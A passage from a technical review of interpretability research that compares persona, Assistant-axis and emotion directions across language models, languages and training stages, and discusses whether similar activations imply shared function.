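When the deviations are a tenth as long as the mean, two completely unrelated deviations still give a full cosine of 0.99.

Measurements from another model suggest that s could be about this small. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B. The axis had a length of 23 in English, while the average length of an activation ranged from 123 to 184 depending on the language, giving a ratio of 0.13 to 0.19. If Gemma's ratio is similar, a full cosine of 0.99 requires a c of only 0.36 to 0.71. The two models could therefore differ noticeably in how they distinguish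 roles despite cosines above 0.99, though these cosines do show that instruction tuning hardly changed the direction of the mean.

A simple control would be to compare the vectors for different roles, such as the base model's ghost and the instruction-tuned model's consultant. If those also have a cosine above 0.99, the figure contains no information about individual roles. This is plausible, because Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 between random pairs of activations in Qwen3-8B.

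A shared mean also raises correlations in behavioural data. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how changing one attribute of a persona shifts a model's answers, and fitted multipliers that describe how training changes those shifts. The multipliers correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 between differently worded prompts when the shared mean was left in, and at 0.15 to 0.63 when it was removed.

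The common mean accounts for the high role cosines but doesn't explain why the components differ. PC2 and PC3 may have rotated into each other because their variances are close. If so, the principal angles between the two models' top-three subspaces would be small.

The ten extreme roles published for each Gemma component in the comparison with Qwen and Llama are the same ten listed under "base" in the comparison of the two Gemmas. The "instruct" list shares only three of the ten roles for each component. At least one label must be wrong. If the error is in the three-model comparison, Gemma's poor match on PC2 and PC3 may partly result from comparing a base model with two instruction-tuned ones.

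### Persona vectors during pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Each direction was a difference between mean activations. Usable directions appeared as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining. The earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the same trait's direction at the end of pretraining, and the cosine rose steadily over later checkpoints. Directions at neighbouring checkpoints remained similar throughout.

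A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of 73°, but it is many times the chance level for a model thousands of coordinates wide. Early directions could also steer the finished chat model towards the trait, so they had something relevant in common with the later ones. The low cosine may understate this similarity, because coordinates can drift during a training run, as McCann's two Pythia checkpoints suggest. The early directions are probably also noisy, because each came from at most 100 responses per prompt type and a judge rejected many of the early model's attempts. Repeating the extraction at the earliest checkpoint would help separate noise from real change.

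### Assistant directions in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues extracted an Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B for each of 31 languages. They used a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated from English. Each axis is a difference of means from the same layer, so the signed cosine is the right measure.

The cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Two separate runs in English had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two in Swahili had a cosine of 0.886. The Swahili direction is therefore noisier, but noise does not explain its low cosine with English, because correcting for replicate agreement raises that cosine only to 0.41. The corrected cosine for Spanish is uncertain because its replicate agreement is unknown. It would be 0.94 if Spanish replicate agreement were as high as that of English, and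 0.98 if it were as low as that of Swahili.

The cosine was lower for languages with less text on the web, which Yoo and colleagues measured by each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive.

| Share of web pages | Languages | Mean cosine with English | Responses judged to be full role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68% |
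| Below 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 38% |

Filtering could have caused the pattern. In the least common languages, the judge rejected most of the responses (last column), so the role averages rest on fewer responses and perhaps on the easiest roles. Yoo and colleagues repeated the analysis without the filter, and the rank correlation between web share and cosine stayed at 0.774. This rules out unequal numbers of role vectors as the cause. But the unfiltered role averages for these languages include many responses in which the model wasn't fully playing the role, so the comparison is still uneven. A stricter test would rebuild the English direction using only the combinations of role and question that passed the filter in Swahili.

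Poor translation is harder to rule out. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that no native speakers checked the prompts. Translations are probably also worse for languages with a smaller share of the web. If both Swahili runs used the same translated prompts, any mistranslation would have affected both, so their agreement is not evidence that the translations were good. Yoo and colleagues point out that the default Assistant's activations, which involve no role prompts or judge, follow the same pattern. But those activations still depend on translated questions. They also contain information about the language itself, which the subtraction in the Assistant Axis should mostly cancel.

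The tokenizer probably contributes as well. It splits rarer languages into more, shorter pieces, and tokens per character correlated with the cosine at −0.875, slightly more strongly than web share did. In a regression with both, each remained significant, with coefficients of 0.49 for web share and −0.43 for tokens per character.

The size of the differences also depends on how the direction is constructed. Yoo and colleagues tried a second method, which contrasts the Assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis. This raised the mean cosine with English for the least common languages from 0.58 to 0.71, but the order of the three groups stayed the same. For the most common languages, changing the method moved the direction more than changing the language from English did. The two methods' directions for the same language had a mean cosine of 0.77, lower than the cosine between those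 languages and English under either method.

Yoo and colleagues conclude that the model has no single representation of the Assistant across languages, but their results are compatible with a large component shared by the languages' directions. Among the 29 languages other than English and Chinese, the mean cosine between pairs was 0.785, higher than those languages' mean cosine with English (about 0.75). If every pair had a cosine of 0.785, each direction would have a cosine of about 0.88 with the average of the other 28. English is therefore a poor reference point, because comparing each language with the average of the others would make the directions look more alike. In steering experiments, a language's own direction increased harmful assistance by 2.1 percentage points more than the English direction did.

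The Chinese direction is the strongest evidence that some of the differences are real. Chinese is among the most common languages on the web, and Qwen's Chinese developer probably trained the model on an even larger share of it, so poor translation and scarce data are unlikely explanations. Yet the Chinese direction had a cosine of only 0.62 with English and averaged 0.51 with the other 29 languages. It was also the longest of the 31, meaning the default Assistant and role-play averages were furthest apart in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that training on politically sensitive topics may have made rule-following a larger part of the Assistant persona in Chinese. Their 50 questions are mostly about everyday life and general social issues, so this explanation would require the training to have affected the persona well beyond politics.

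## Emotion directions compared across model sizes and training stages

Lu and colleagues had no independent ratings to check their persona components against. Emotion components are easier to check because psychologists have collected people's ratings of emotion words for decades. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic used such ratings in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026). They extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that PC1 followed valence (pleasantness) and PC2 followed arousal. Other researchers have since looked for the same two axes in open models of different sizes, before and after instruction tuning.

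### The same method in Claude and Gemma

Anthropic released neither its code nor its stories. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the method from the published description and applied it to the base version of Gemma 2 27B:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 stories, without naming the emotion.
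2. Gemma processed each story, and Hollowell averaged its residual-stream activations from the 50th token onwards at layer 31 of 46.
3. The vector for an emotion was the average over its 1,200 stories minus the average over all emotions.
4. Hollowell ran PCA on Gemma's activations for 500 emotionally neutral dialogues and removed the leading directions, which held half of the variance in those dialogues, from every emotion vector.
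5. A second PCA, on the 171 cleaned vectors, gave the components to compare with Claude's.

Hollowell fixed the signs with anchor emotions chosen before any comparison. On PC1, words such as "cheerful" had to be positive and words such as "terrified" negative. On PC2, "furious" and "ecstatic" had to be positive and "calm" negative. The correlations in the table cover the 45 emotions that also appear in the human ratings from 1977.

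| Source of the vectors | PC1 share | PC2 share | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 27% | About 14% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B base, layer 31 | 26.7% | 13.4% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B base, token embeddings | 23.1% | 14.5% | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Hollowell's 95% intervals for Gemma at layer 31 are 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Each interval includes Claude's value, so 45 emotions are too few to tell the two models apart on either correlation.

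The last row is a control that uses token embeddings, the fixed vectors a model looks up for each token before any layer runs. Hollowell averaged these vectors over the same stories and repeated the other steps, so the result depends only on which tokens the stories contain, not on their order or context.

Hollowell counts the match in PC1's share (26.7% against about 27%) among the strongest quantitative agreements with the original study. The control makes this match less impressive, because the embeddings alone give 23.1%. The share also varies a lot across Gemma's layers, reaching 43% at layer 10 and falling to about 27% only around layer 31. However, Hollowell chose layer 31 in advance, following Anthropic in using the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. PC1's correlation with valence is better evidence of a common axis, since it is much higher at layer 31 than in the embeddings.

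### Why arousal did not count as replicated

Hollowell does not count the arousal axis as replicated, even though its correlation of 0.67 is almost the same as Claude's. Hollowell required each axis to stay stable when the set of emotions or the layer changed, and the arousal axis was not stable under either change. PC2 was also the less reliable axis in the six-emotion study by Xing and colleagues.

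The eigengap explains much of this. PC3 held 11.6% of the variance in Gemma, only 1.8 percentage points less than PC2, whereas PC1 held over 13 points more than PC2. Collecting more stories would not help, because the existing ones already determine the order of PC2 and PC3 very precisely for this list of emotions. When Hollowell resampled the stories in a later analysis, PC2's share had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points.

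The main weakness is the choice of emotion words. If the 171 words were a random sample from a larger vocabulary of emotions, another sample of 171 would put PC2 and PC3 in the wrong order about 18% of the time, by the rough formula for the standard error of a variance, λ√(2/n). A shorter list would do so more often. Hollowell repeated PCA on random subsets of 27 emotions. In two out of three subsets, a component other than PC2 best matched arousal, and the median correlation between PC2 and arousal fell to 0.43.

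Changing the layer has a similar effect. PC2's correlation with arousal was −0.41 at layer 26, where arousal lay mostly along PC3, and 0.67 at layer 31. The correlation for the best combination of PC2 and PC3 rose only from 0.71 to 0.75. The plane of PC2 and PC3 therefore contained the information about arousal at both layers, and the main change was in how PCA divided that plane into two components. Comparing PC2 alone would have suggested a major reorganization.

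### Six Gemma models in one comparison

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, October 2026) extended the work to six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Hollowell ran the same stories through all six and took activations from the layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

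| Model | PC1 share | PC2 share | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 12.8% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 12.7% | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 13.9% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 13.6% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 13.4% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 12.9% | 0.77 | 0.58 |

PC1's share of the variance fell as the models grew, although Hollowell had predicted a rise. PC1's correlation with valence hardly changed. The effective number of dimensions, calculated from the eigenvalues, rose from 6.9 in the smallest base model to 8.4 in the largest. A high score correlation between the PC1s of the 2B and 27B models would not show this change.

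Hollowell compared PC1 and PC2 together by treating each emotion's two scores as a point on a plane and using Procrustes alignment to rotate one model's points onto another's. Three of the nine comparisons were between base and tuned versions of the same size, and six were between different sizes with the same training. The best rotation never exceeded 2.2 degrees. The mismatch left after rotation, called the disparity, was 0.016 to 0.049 in eight comparisons and 0.0048 in the ninth, between the tuned 9B and 27B models.

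These disparities are small, but they are larger than story sampling would produce. For each model, Hollowell drew new sets of 1,200 stories per emotion, with replacement from the originals, and aligned 500 pairs of the resulting maps. In every model, 95% of the pairs had a disparity of 0.0070 or less. If Hollowell used the standard definition, the square root of the disparity is the typical distance between an emotion's two positions, as a fraction of its typical distance from the centre of the map. That fraction is 13% to 22% for the eight pairs of models, compared with 8% for a disparity of 0.0070. So the maps place each emotion in roughly the same position, and 1,200 stories per emotion are enough to detect the small differences that remain.

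Some of these maps could have appeared identical in a smaller study. Sampling error in squared distances is inversely proportional to the number of stories, so with 300 stories per emotion the limit would be about 0.028, above the smallest of the eight disparities. The limit is also too high in one respect, because all six models processed the same stories and some of their sampling errors should cancel when two models are compared. The ninth pair, with a disparity of 0.0048, could therefore still contain a real difference. However, the limit accounts only for new stories on the same 100 topics, and new topics would probably add more variation.

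### A stable plane with an unstable arousal axis

The maps line up to within 2.2 degrees even though PC2's correlation with arousal ranges from 0.36 to 0.67. Hollowell observes in the paper's discussion that arousal accounts for less variance than valence, is almost absent from the token embeddings, and depends on which emotions are included. These are reasons to expect an unstable axis, but they don't explain how the plane can still be stable.

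The paper's appendix reports that the best combination of PC2 and PC3 correlated with arousal at 0.725 to 0.750 in all six models. The two components together therefore carry about the same amount of information about arousal in each model, but the models differ in how much of it falls on PC2.

The 2.2-degree limit doesn't capture this difference, because it covers only rotation within the plane of PC1 and PC2. If PC2 turns out of that plane towards PC3, the turn shows up as disparity instead. Its size can be estimated from correlations with arousal. In the 2B base model, arousal had a correlation of 0.50 with PC2 and 0.72 with the best combination of PC2 and PC3. If the scores on the two components are uncorrelated, that combination lies arccos(0.50/0.72), or about 46°, from PC2. In the 27B base model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.75, which gives about 26°.

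So if both models share the same plane of PC2 and PC3, PC2 has turned by 20° within it. The two models' PC2 scores would still correlate at 0.94. With PC1 unchanged, the disparity would be about 0.04, within the range Hollowell observed. The calculation is approximate, because scores that are uncorrelated across 171 emotions can be slightly correlated across the 45 with ratings. But it shows that a turn almost invisible on the map is enough to change the correlation with arousal from 0.50 to 0.67.

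The same calculation casts doubt on the apparent improvement with size. Among the base models, PC2's correlation with arousal rose by 0.17 from 2B to 27B. But two-thirds of the way through the 2B model's 26 layers falls between layers 17 and 18, and Hollowell had rounded down to 17. At layer 18 the correlation was 0.66, which reduces the rise to 0.01. Among the tuned models, the rise shrank from 0.22 to 0.12. Hollowell therefore treats the trend as a lead to follow up rather than a finding. Reporting the combined correlation with PC2 and PC3 alongside the correlation with PC2 alone would have shown that most of the apparent gain was arousal moving from one component to the other.

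When Hollowell repeated the PCA on only the 45 rated emotions, arousal moved to PC3 in all six models. Even this result is fragile, because when the 45 emotions were repeatedly sampled at random, arousal returned to PC2 in 25% to 36% of draws, depending on the model.

### Predicting emotions that the map has not seen

The maps of PC1 and PC2 use only two scores per emotion. Hollowell also compared the full vectors, which have 2,304, 3,584 or 4,608 coordinates depending on model size, using a version of Procrustes alignment that allows different numbers of coordinates, plus one overall change of scale. Hollowell fitted each alignment on four-fifths of the emotions and used it to predict the vectors for the other fifth in the target model. A prediction has rank 1 if the nearest of all 171 target vectors belongs to the right emotion.

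The median rank was 1 for all 15 pairs of models, and one of the 2,565 predictions missed. The test is demanding because the list contains near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared", whose vectors in the 27B base model had a cosine of 0.987. For the map from the 2B base model to the 27B base model, the predicted vectors had a median cosine of 0.972 with the correct ones. Hollowell shuffled the emotion labels and refitted this map 10,000 times, and no shuffle did as well.

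This success depends very little on PC1 and PC2. With both components removed from each model, the maps still placed 96.5% of the emotions at rank 1 in the comparison Hollowell had chosen as the main test. When the maps used only the source model's first two components, the median rank was 17. The test is therefore good evidence that the models share many directions among the emotions, but weak evidence about any particular direction.

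The embedding control weakens the result further. Hollowell built emotion vectors from each model's token embeddings, before any layer had run, then fitted new maps and tested all 30 combinations of source and target. Every held-out emotion ranked first, and the median cosines were 0.943 to 0.958, only slightly below the earlier 0.969 to 0.982. Similar computation in the layers can't explain this match, so the comparable match at later layers can't show that the models share such computation.

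A short calculation shows why the embeddings do so well. Let f be a list of how often each token in the vocabulary occurs in the stories about one emotion, and f̄ the average of these lists over all emotions. If E is the embedding table, with one row per token, the emotion's vector before cleaning is

v = Eᵀ(f − f̄)

The six models share a tokenizer and processed the same stories, so f and f̄ are identical for all of them and only E differs. The dot product of two emotion vectors is then

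v · v′ = (f − f̄)ᵀ EEᵀ (f′ − f̄)

If the embeddings were random vectors of equal length, EEᵀ would be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, like the table of dot products for random activations. The arrangement of the emotions would then mostly reflect how much vocabulary their stories share, in any model. Two tables of unrelated random numbers would probably also pass the retrieval test.

Hollowell's test with different stories supports the same conclusion. Building the source vectors from 50 topics and the target vectors from the other 50 lowered the share of emotions at rank 1 to between 87% and 92%. Comparing word counts, with no model and no fitted map, reached 88% on the same split. Removing single-word emotion names did not change the word-count result, so they were not responsible for it.

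The layers strengthen the correlations of the first two principal components with valence and arousal. Across the six models, PC1's correlation with valence rose from 0.48–0.51 in the embeddings to 0.71–0.78 at the later layer, and PC2's correlation with arousal rose from 0.13–0.18 to 0.36–0.67. Retrieval was already perfect in the embeddings, so it could not show these increases.

It is not yet known whether the later valence axis is the embedding axis carried forward or a new one. The two axes share coordinates within a single model, so the cosine similarity between them is meaningful, and Hollowell suggests measuring it.

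### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Averaged over the three model sizes, instruction tuning raised PC1's correlation with valence by 0.056 and lowered PC2's correlation with arousal by 0.083. Hollowell had decided in advance to disregard changes below 0.15, so neither counts as an effect.

That threshold was stricter than necessary because Hollowell had derived it as if the base and tuned correlations came from separate samples of emotions, although both use the same 45. A later bootstrap that accounted for the shared emotions gave intervals of 0.030 to 0.091 for the change in the valence correlation and −0.129 to −0.045 for arousal, so both changes are probably real but small. The arousal correlation could again have fallen because PC2 rotated slightly towards PC3.

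"Regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" were among the emotions that moved furthest on the map at every size, and the rankings of all emotions by distance moved correlated at 0.81 between 2B and 27B. Hollowell tested whether tuning had particularly affected moral emotions such as guilt and found no detectable effect, but the test included only seven such emotions. The ranking could also be stable if PC2 turned towards PC3, because each emotion would then move in proportion to the size of its PC3 score. Comparing the distances with those scores would be an easy check.

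Hollowell also measured how strongly neutral text activates each emotion vector before and after tuning, by averaging the cosine between the tuned model's vector and each model's activations on the 500 neutral dialogues. This gives each model a profile of 171 numbers, one per emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues had made a similar comparison in Claude, with different prompts and token positions, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the base and finished models' profiles on neutral prompts.

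| Size | Correlation of base and tuned profiles | After subtracting each model's mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.997 | 0.83 |
| 9B | 0.999 | −0.12 |
| 27B | 0.999 | 0.95 |

The first column of correlations mostly reflects each model's mean activation, which barely changes with tuning. A shared mean activation may have inflated the role-vector cosines for Gemma in the same way.

The −0.12 is also misleading, because a few coordinates with very large variance dominate what remains in the 9B models after the mean is subtracted. Leaving out the largest of these raised the correlation to 0.77, and leaving out the largest 21 raised it to 0.96. Leaving out 21 random coordinates did not have this effect in any of 200 draws. The same pair of models can therefore look identical, unrelated or very similar, depending on how the analyst treats the mean and the largest coordinates.

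### Stories from different authors

Every Gemma 2 result above depends on stories written by one model, Claude. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion, then ran both models on both sets of stories. The highest correlation between PC1 and valence across layers was 0.72 to 0.83 in all four combinations. The correlation between PC2 and arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. With Apertus's stories, its highest value was 0.17 in Apertus and 0.21 in Gemma, compared with 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's stories.

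Gemma's stories gave higher values in both models, so van der Ben and colleagues attribute the difference to the stories and not to a model recognizing its own writing. They suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. With nine stories per emotion, compared with Hollowell's 1,200, sampling error could be substantial. More sets of stories from each author would help separate sampling error from a real difference in style.

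The study also compared layers within each model using CKA, the similarity score that ignores rotation. In Gemma-4-E4B, CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers. But on stories written by Apertus, PC1's correlation with valence peaked at layer 16 and was near zero by layer 18. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the emotions kept their arrangement across layers while the valence axis shifted. Valence may merely have moved from PC1 to PC2, which would barely change CKA. Correlating valence with the first several components at each layer would test this.

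The cosines between valence directions at different layers are harder to interpret. In Apertus, with its own stories, none exceeded 0.49 in absolute value, even between neighbouring layers. That is surprisingly low, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and Apertus's later layers were very similar by CKA. The low values may be partly due to how Van der Ben and colleagues chose the directions. They used PC1 where it correlated significantly with valence, and otherwise the direction that correlated most strongly with valence. With 171 emotions and thousands of coordinates, many directions fit the ratings perfectly, so unless the fit was constrained, the choice among them could vary arbitrarily from layer to layer.

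### When the extraction method changes

Hollowell kept the method fixed across models partly because of a warning from Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*. Jeong compared 12 models with one to eight billion parameters by the rank correlation between their tables of cosines for 21 emotions. Using one method throughout, Jeong found correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between instruction-tuned models from five families, and of 0.92 or higher between the base and tuned versions within each of those families.

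The exception was the sixth family, where Gemma-3 1B base's agreement with every other model, including its own tuned version, was only 0.17 to 0.25. Its activations for unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.997. Jeong therefore regards the low agreement as unreliable, not as evidence of a different arrangement of emotions, and recommends reporting this average alongside any comparison. Shifting all the entries in a table or multiplying them by a positive number would not have helped, because neither changes a rank correlation.

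Jeong then compared two methods of extracting emotion vectors from the same model. Comprehension-based extraction uses activations from when the model processes existing passages, while generation-based extraction uses those from when it writes its own. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that generation gave better-separated vectors in all seven comparable cases.

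| What changed | Agreement in Mistral 7B | Agreement in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension or generation | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings within generation | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, within generation | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Both method and precision | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The eight settings include the number of prompts and samples, the layer, the token position, and whether the researcher subtracts a neutral baseline or the mean of all emotions. Changing them together reduced agreement within one model to far below the agreement between different models when the method was fixed. A low similarity between directions from two separate papers may therefore be due entirely to differences in method.

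These low values could, however, reflect chance variation rather than a difference in what the methods measure. One set of settings used a single prompt and a single sample, while the other used 50 samples per emotion. A vector from one generated passage varies a lot by chance, so repeating the same method might also give low agreement. Mistral's results fit this explanation, since changing both the method and the precision gave higher agreement (0.41) than changing the method alone (0.09). Comparing repeated runs of each method would show whether chance explains the low values.

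The paper also describes one condition in the eight-settings comparison inconsistently. According to the text, this condition used 8-bit numbers and was the same as the 8-bit condition in the precision comparison, but according to a figure caption, it used 16-bit numbers. The two conditions can't be the same, because they gave different agreements (0.02 and 0.22 in Mistral). If the condition in the eight-settings comparison did use 8-bit numbers, that comparison changed the precision as well as the eight settings.

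The 16-bit and 8-bit models in the precision comparison may also have produced different stories. Each model wrote its own by always choosing the most probable next token, and a small rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it. Hollowell compared 16-bit and 32-bit precision on identical text, and the emotion vectors had an average cosine of at least 0.9999. Running Jeong's 16-bit and 8-bit models on the same stories would separate the effect of precision on the activations from its effect on the writing.

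## Whether aligned directions do the same work

The persona and emotion studies show that different models arrange the same roles or emotions in similar ways, but not that the models use those arrangements in the same way when generating text. The claim that two models "share" a direction can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The models' activations vary in similar ways | Cosines, principal angles, score correlations, CKA |
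| The same information can be read from both | Accuracy of a classifier or fitted map on held-out inputs |
| Both models use the information in the same way | Interventions that change the activations and measure the output |

The similarity of two networks' principal components doesn't determine whether their outputs match. Suppose the activations in the four-input example are a hidden layer, and the network's output is the sum of the PC1 and PC2 scores, which have variances 4 and 1. Multiplying every PC2 score by 4 and dividing the output's weight on it by 4 leaves the output unchanged for every input. But the variance along that direction rises to 16, so it becomes PC1, and the absolute cosine between the old and new PC1s is 0. Two networks can also have identical hidden activations, and therefore a perfect score on every similarity measure, while one output depends only on PC1 and the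 other only on PC2. In that case, the two outputs are uncorrelated.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a general version for linear networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. This leaves so much freedom that they could arrange one network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while it still solved its task perfectly. Requiring the network to generalize well or to be robust to noisy inputs doesn't remove this freedom. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights does constrain the activations, and makes the similarity between the activations for different inputs depend on the task. Similar activations in two trained networks may therefore reflect robustness to weight noise as well as a shared function.

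In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues, but the two papers define function differently. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the answer that the other lacks. If two layers contain the same information about the input, they also contain the same information about anything that can be calculated from the input. This result is about what a new classifier could read from the activations, whereas Braun and colleagues study what the network's existing weights compute.

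Almudévar and Ortega also analyse model stitching, which feeds one model's activations through a fitted map into the later layers of another. They show that stitching has to succeed in both directions. For example, a layer's input always contains enough information to produce its output, but the output may not contain enough to recover the input. As with the similarity measures, the result depends on how flexible the map is.

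### High similarity without task information

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested how much a high similarity score guarantees. Using several similarity measures and recordings of monkeys' brains from five experiments, they adjusted random noise by gradient descent until its similarity to the recordings was close to 1. As the score rose, they checked how well a classifier could read task information from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey had to attend to the colour or the motion of moving dots.

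In one dataset, CKA came close to its maximum even though the artificial data contained less readable information about the task than the real recordings. Ordinary linear regression had the same problem, as did some versions with regularization and cross-validation.

The threshold for a good score varied by measure and dataset. Cloos and colleagues recorded the score at which a classifier could extract 90% of the task information in the real recordings. For one dataset, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. On a rescaled Procrustes measure, it was about 0.5 for one dataset and 0.8 for another.

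Much of the disagreement comes from how the measures weight the principal components. If noise of equal variance replaces the scores on component k, the similarity between the original and altered data is approximately

CKA ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

NBS ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ

where NBS, the normalized Bures similarity, is the cosine of the angle that Procrustes alignment minimizes. The rescaled Procrustes score turns that angle into a number from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens when noise replaces the weaker of two components.

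| Variances | CKA | NBS | Rescaled Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 100 and 1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

If the task depends on the weaker component, all task information can be lost even when CKA is 0.94 or even 0.9999. In joint optimization on one dataset, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but not vice versa.

The study used artificial data built to raise the scores, but most models are not trained with that goal. It therefore shows that a high score is possible without the relevant information, but not how often this happens in real models. This is more likely when researchers use the score to select or train models.

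*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also favours stricter measures. It compares brain scans of people looking at the same photographs. Measures that preserve geometry or the responses of individual units distinguished brain regions better than measures that allow flexible maps, and a combination of measures did better than any one alone. Distinguishing regions is a useful test of a measure, but passing it doesn't show that two regions with a high score perform the same computation.

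### Why variance is not importance

The variance along a direction doesn't determine how much weight the later layers give it. For a linear output y = w · x, component i contributes

λᵢ (w · vᵢ)²

to the variance of y. A component with variance 100 and an output weight of 1 contributes 100. A component with variance 1 and a weight of 20 contributes 400, although PCA ranks it far lower.

*Fresh in memory* gives a real example of information outside the leading components. The study fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about people with invented names, one set after another. A linear classifier could then distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names it had not been trained on. In the two-set version from the discussion of pooled data, PC1 held less than 7% of the variance and the top ten components together held less than 30%.

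When the researchers averaged the activations for each of the six sets and ran PCA on the averages, two components accounted for 82% of the variance. The plane spanned by those components accounted for only 1.13% of the variance among individual activations, though a random plane in this model's 2,048 dimensions would account for about 0.1%. Two models could therefore agree closely on the leading components of their individual activations even if only one encoded training order.

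After extra fine-tuning, a model trained on two sets could identify which set an unfamiliar name came from with 79.8% accuracy, so its later layers can learn to use this information. The researchers don't claim that the layers use it in normal operation.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, looked for low-variance concepts in 17 language models. They extracted directions for 27 word-level concepts, such as verb forms and male versus female, and measured how each was spread over the principal axes of the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for every token. On average, half of a concept direction's squared length lay outside the axes that held the first 92.6% of the variance, compared with the first 75.8% for random directions.

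This is variance among the rows of the unembedding matrix, so the result doesn't directly show that PCA on activations would miss the same concepts. The two Llama 3.2 models also barely differed from the random baseline, and OLMoE-1B-7B showed the opposite pattern. Acharya and colleagues still describe the pattern as present in all 17 models because a second measure was negative in each. But random directions also score below zero on that measure, at −0.16 and −0.17 in two Qwen models, so OLMoE's −0.08 is weak evidence for the pattern.

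Intervention experiments also gave mixed results. Acharya and colleagues split concept vectors into parts along the highest-variance and lowest-variance tenths of the axes, then added each part to the models' activations. In Gemma 2 2B, at one strength, the high-variance part raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by 4.8%, and the low-variance part raised it by 1.8%. Two Llama models showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not. Parts of speech were slightly easier to read from the high-variance axes in six of eight models, but the other two, both Qwen 2.5 models, showed the reverse. These results support checking low-variance directions, but they don't establish that concepts generally lie there.

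### Can activations alone reveal a model's features?

Some interpretability researchers argue that analysing one layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the data instead of features that the model uses. Suppose long texts in a dataset are usually formal. If a model's activations encode both length and formality, PC1 may combine them, even if the model uses only length. A second model that uses only formality could have the same PC1 scores, because it received the same texts.

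The way a network computes a function can also make PCA directions misleading. For example, ten neurons might together approximate x², with the output depending only on one weighted sum of their activations. PCA finds the directions along which the ten activations vary most, which may differ from the direction given by the sum's weights. In this toy network, the gradient, which describes how the output changes with each activation, points along the direction given by those weights.

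Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. An autoencoder may learn "blue square" as one feature even if later layers read colour and shape separately, because one active feature is sparser than two. The activations alone don't determine whether later layers use colour and shape separately or together.

Critics of this argument reply that activations are still a good place to start, since later layers have to work with the information in them. A description in terms of blue squares can also help people understand a model, even if the model divides the information differently. Weights are also limited, because researchers can't tell from them what the inputs mean without some knowledge of the data. Researchers can test a proposed direction by changing it and observing the output.

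Supporters of this argument accept that such tests help, but point out that a direction close to the one the model uses would also change the output. They favour methods that combine activations with gradients, weights or activations from several layers, though they don't claim to have proved that activation-only methods must fail. For comparisons of principal components, the argument doesn't affect the first claim in the opening table, but it counts against treating a match between components as evidence for the third.

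### Steering vectors carried through token embeddings

Transfer experiments test the third claim more directly. A researcher takes a steering vector from one model, maps it into another model's coordinates, and checks whether it changes behaviour there. An early example is *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), which uses a linear map between two models' word embeddings to transfer a steering matrix. The transferred matrices for GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium performed about as well as the best existing method in the comparison.

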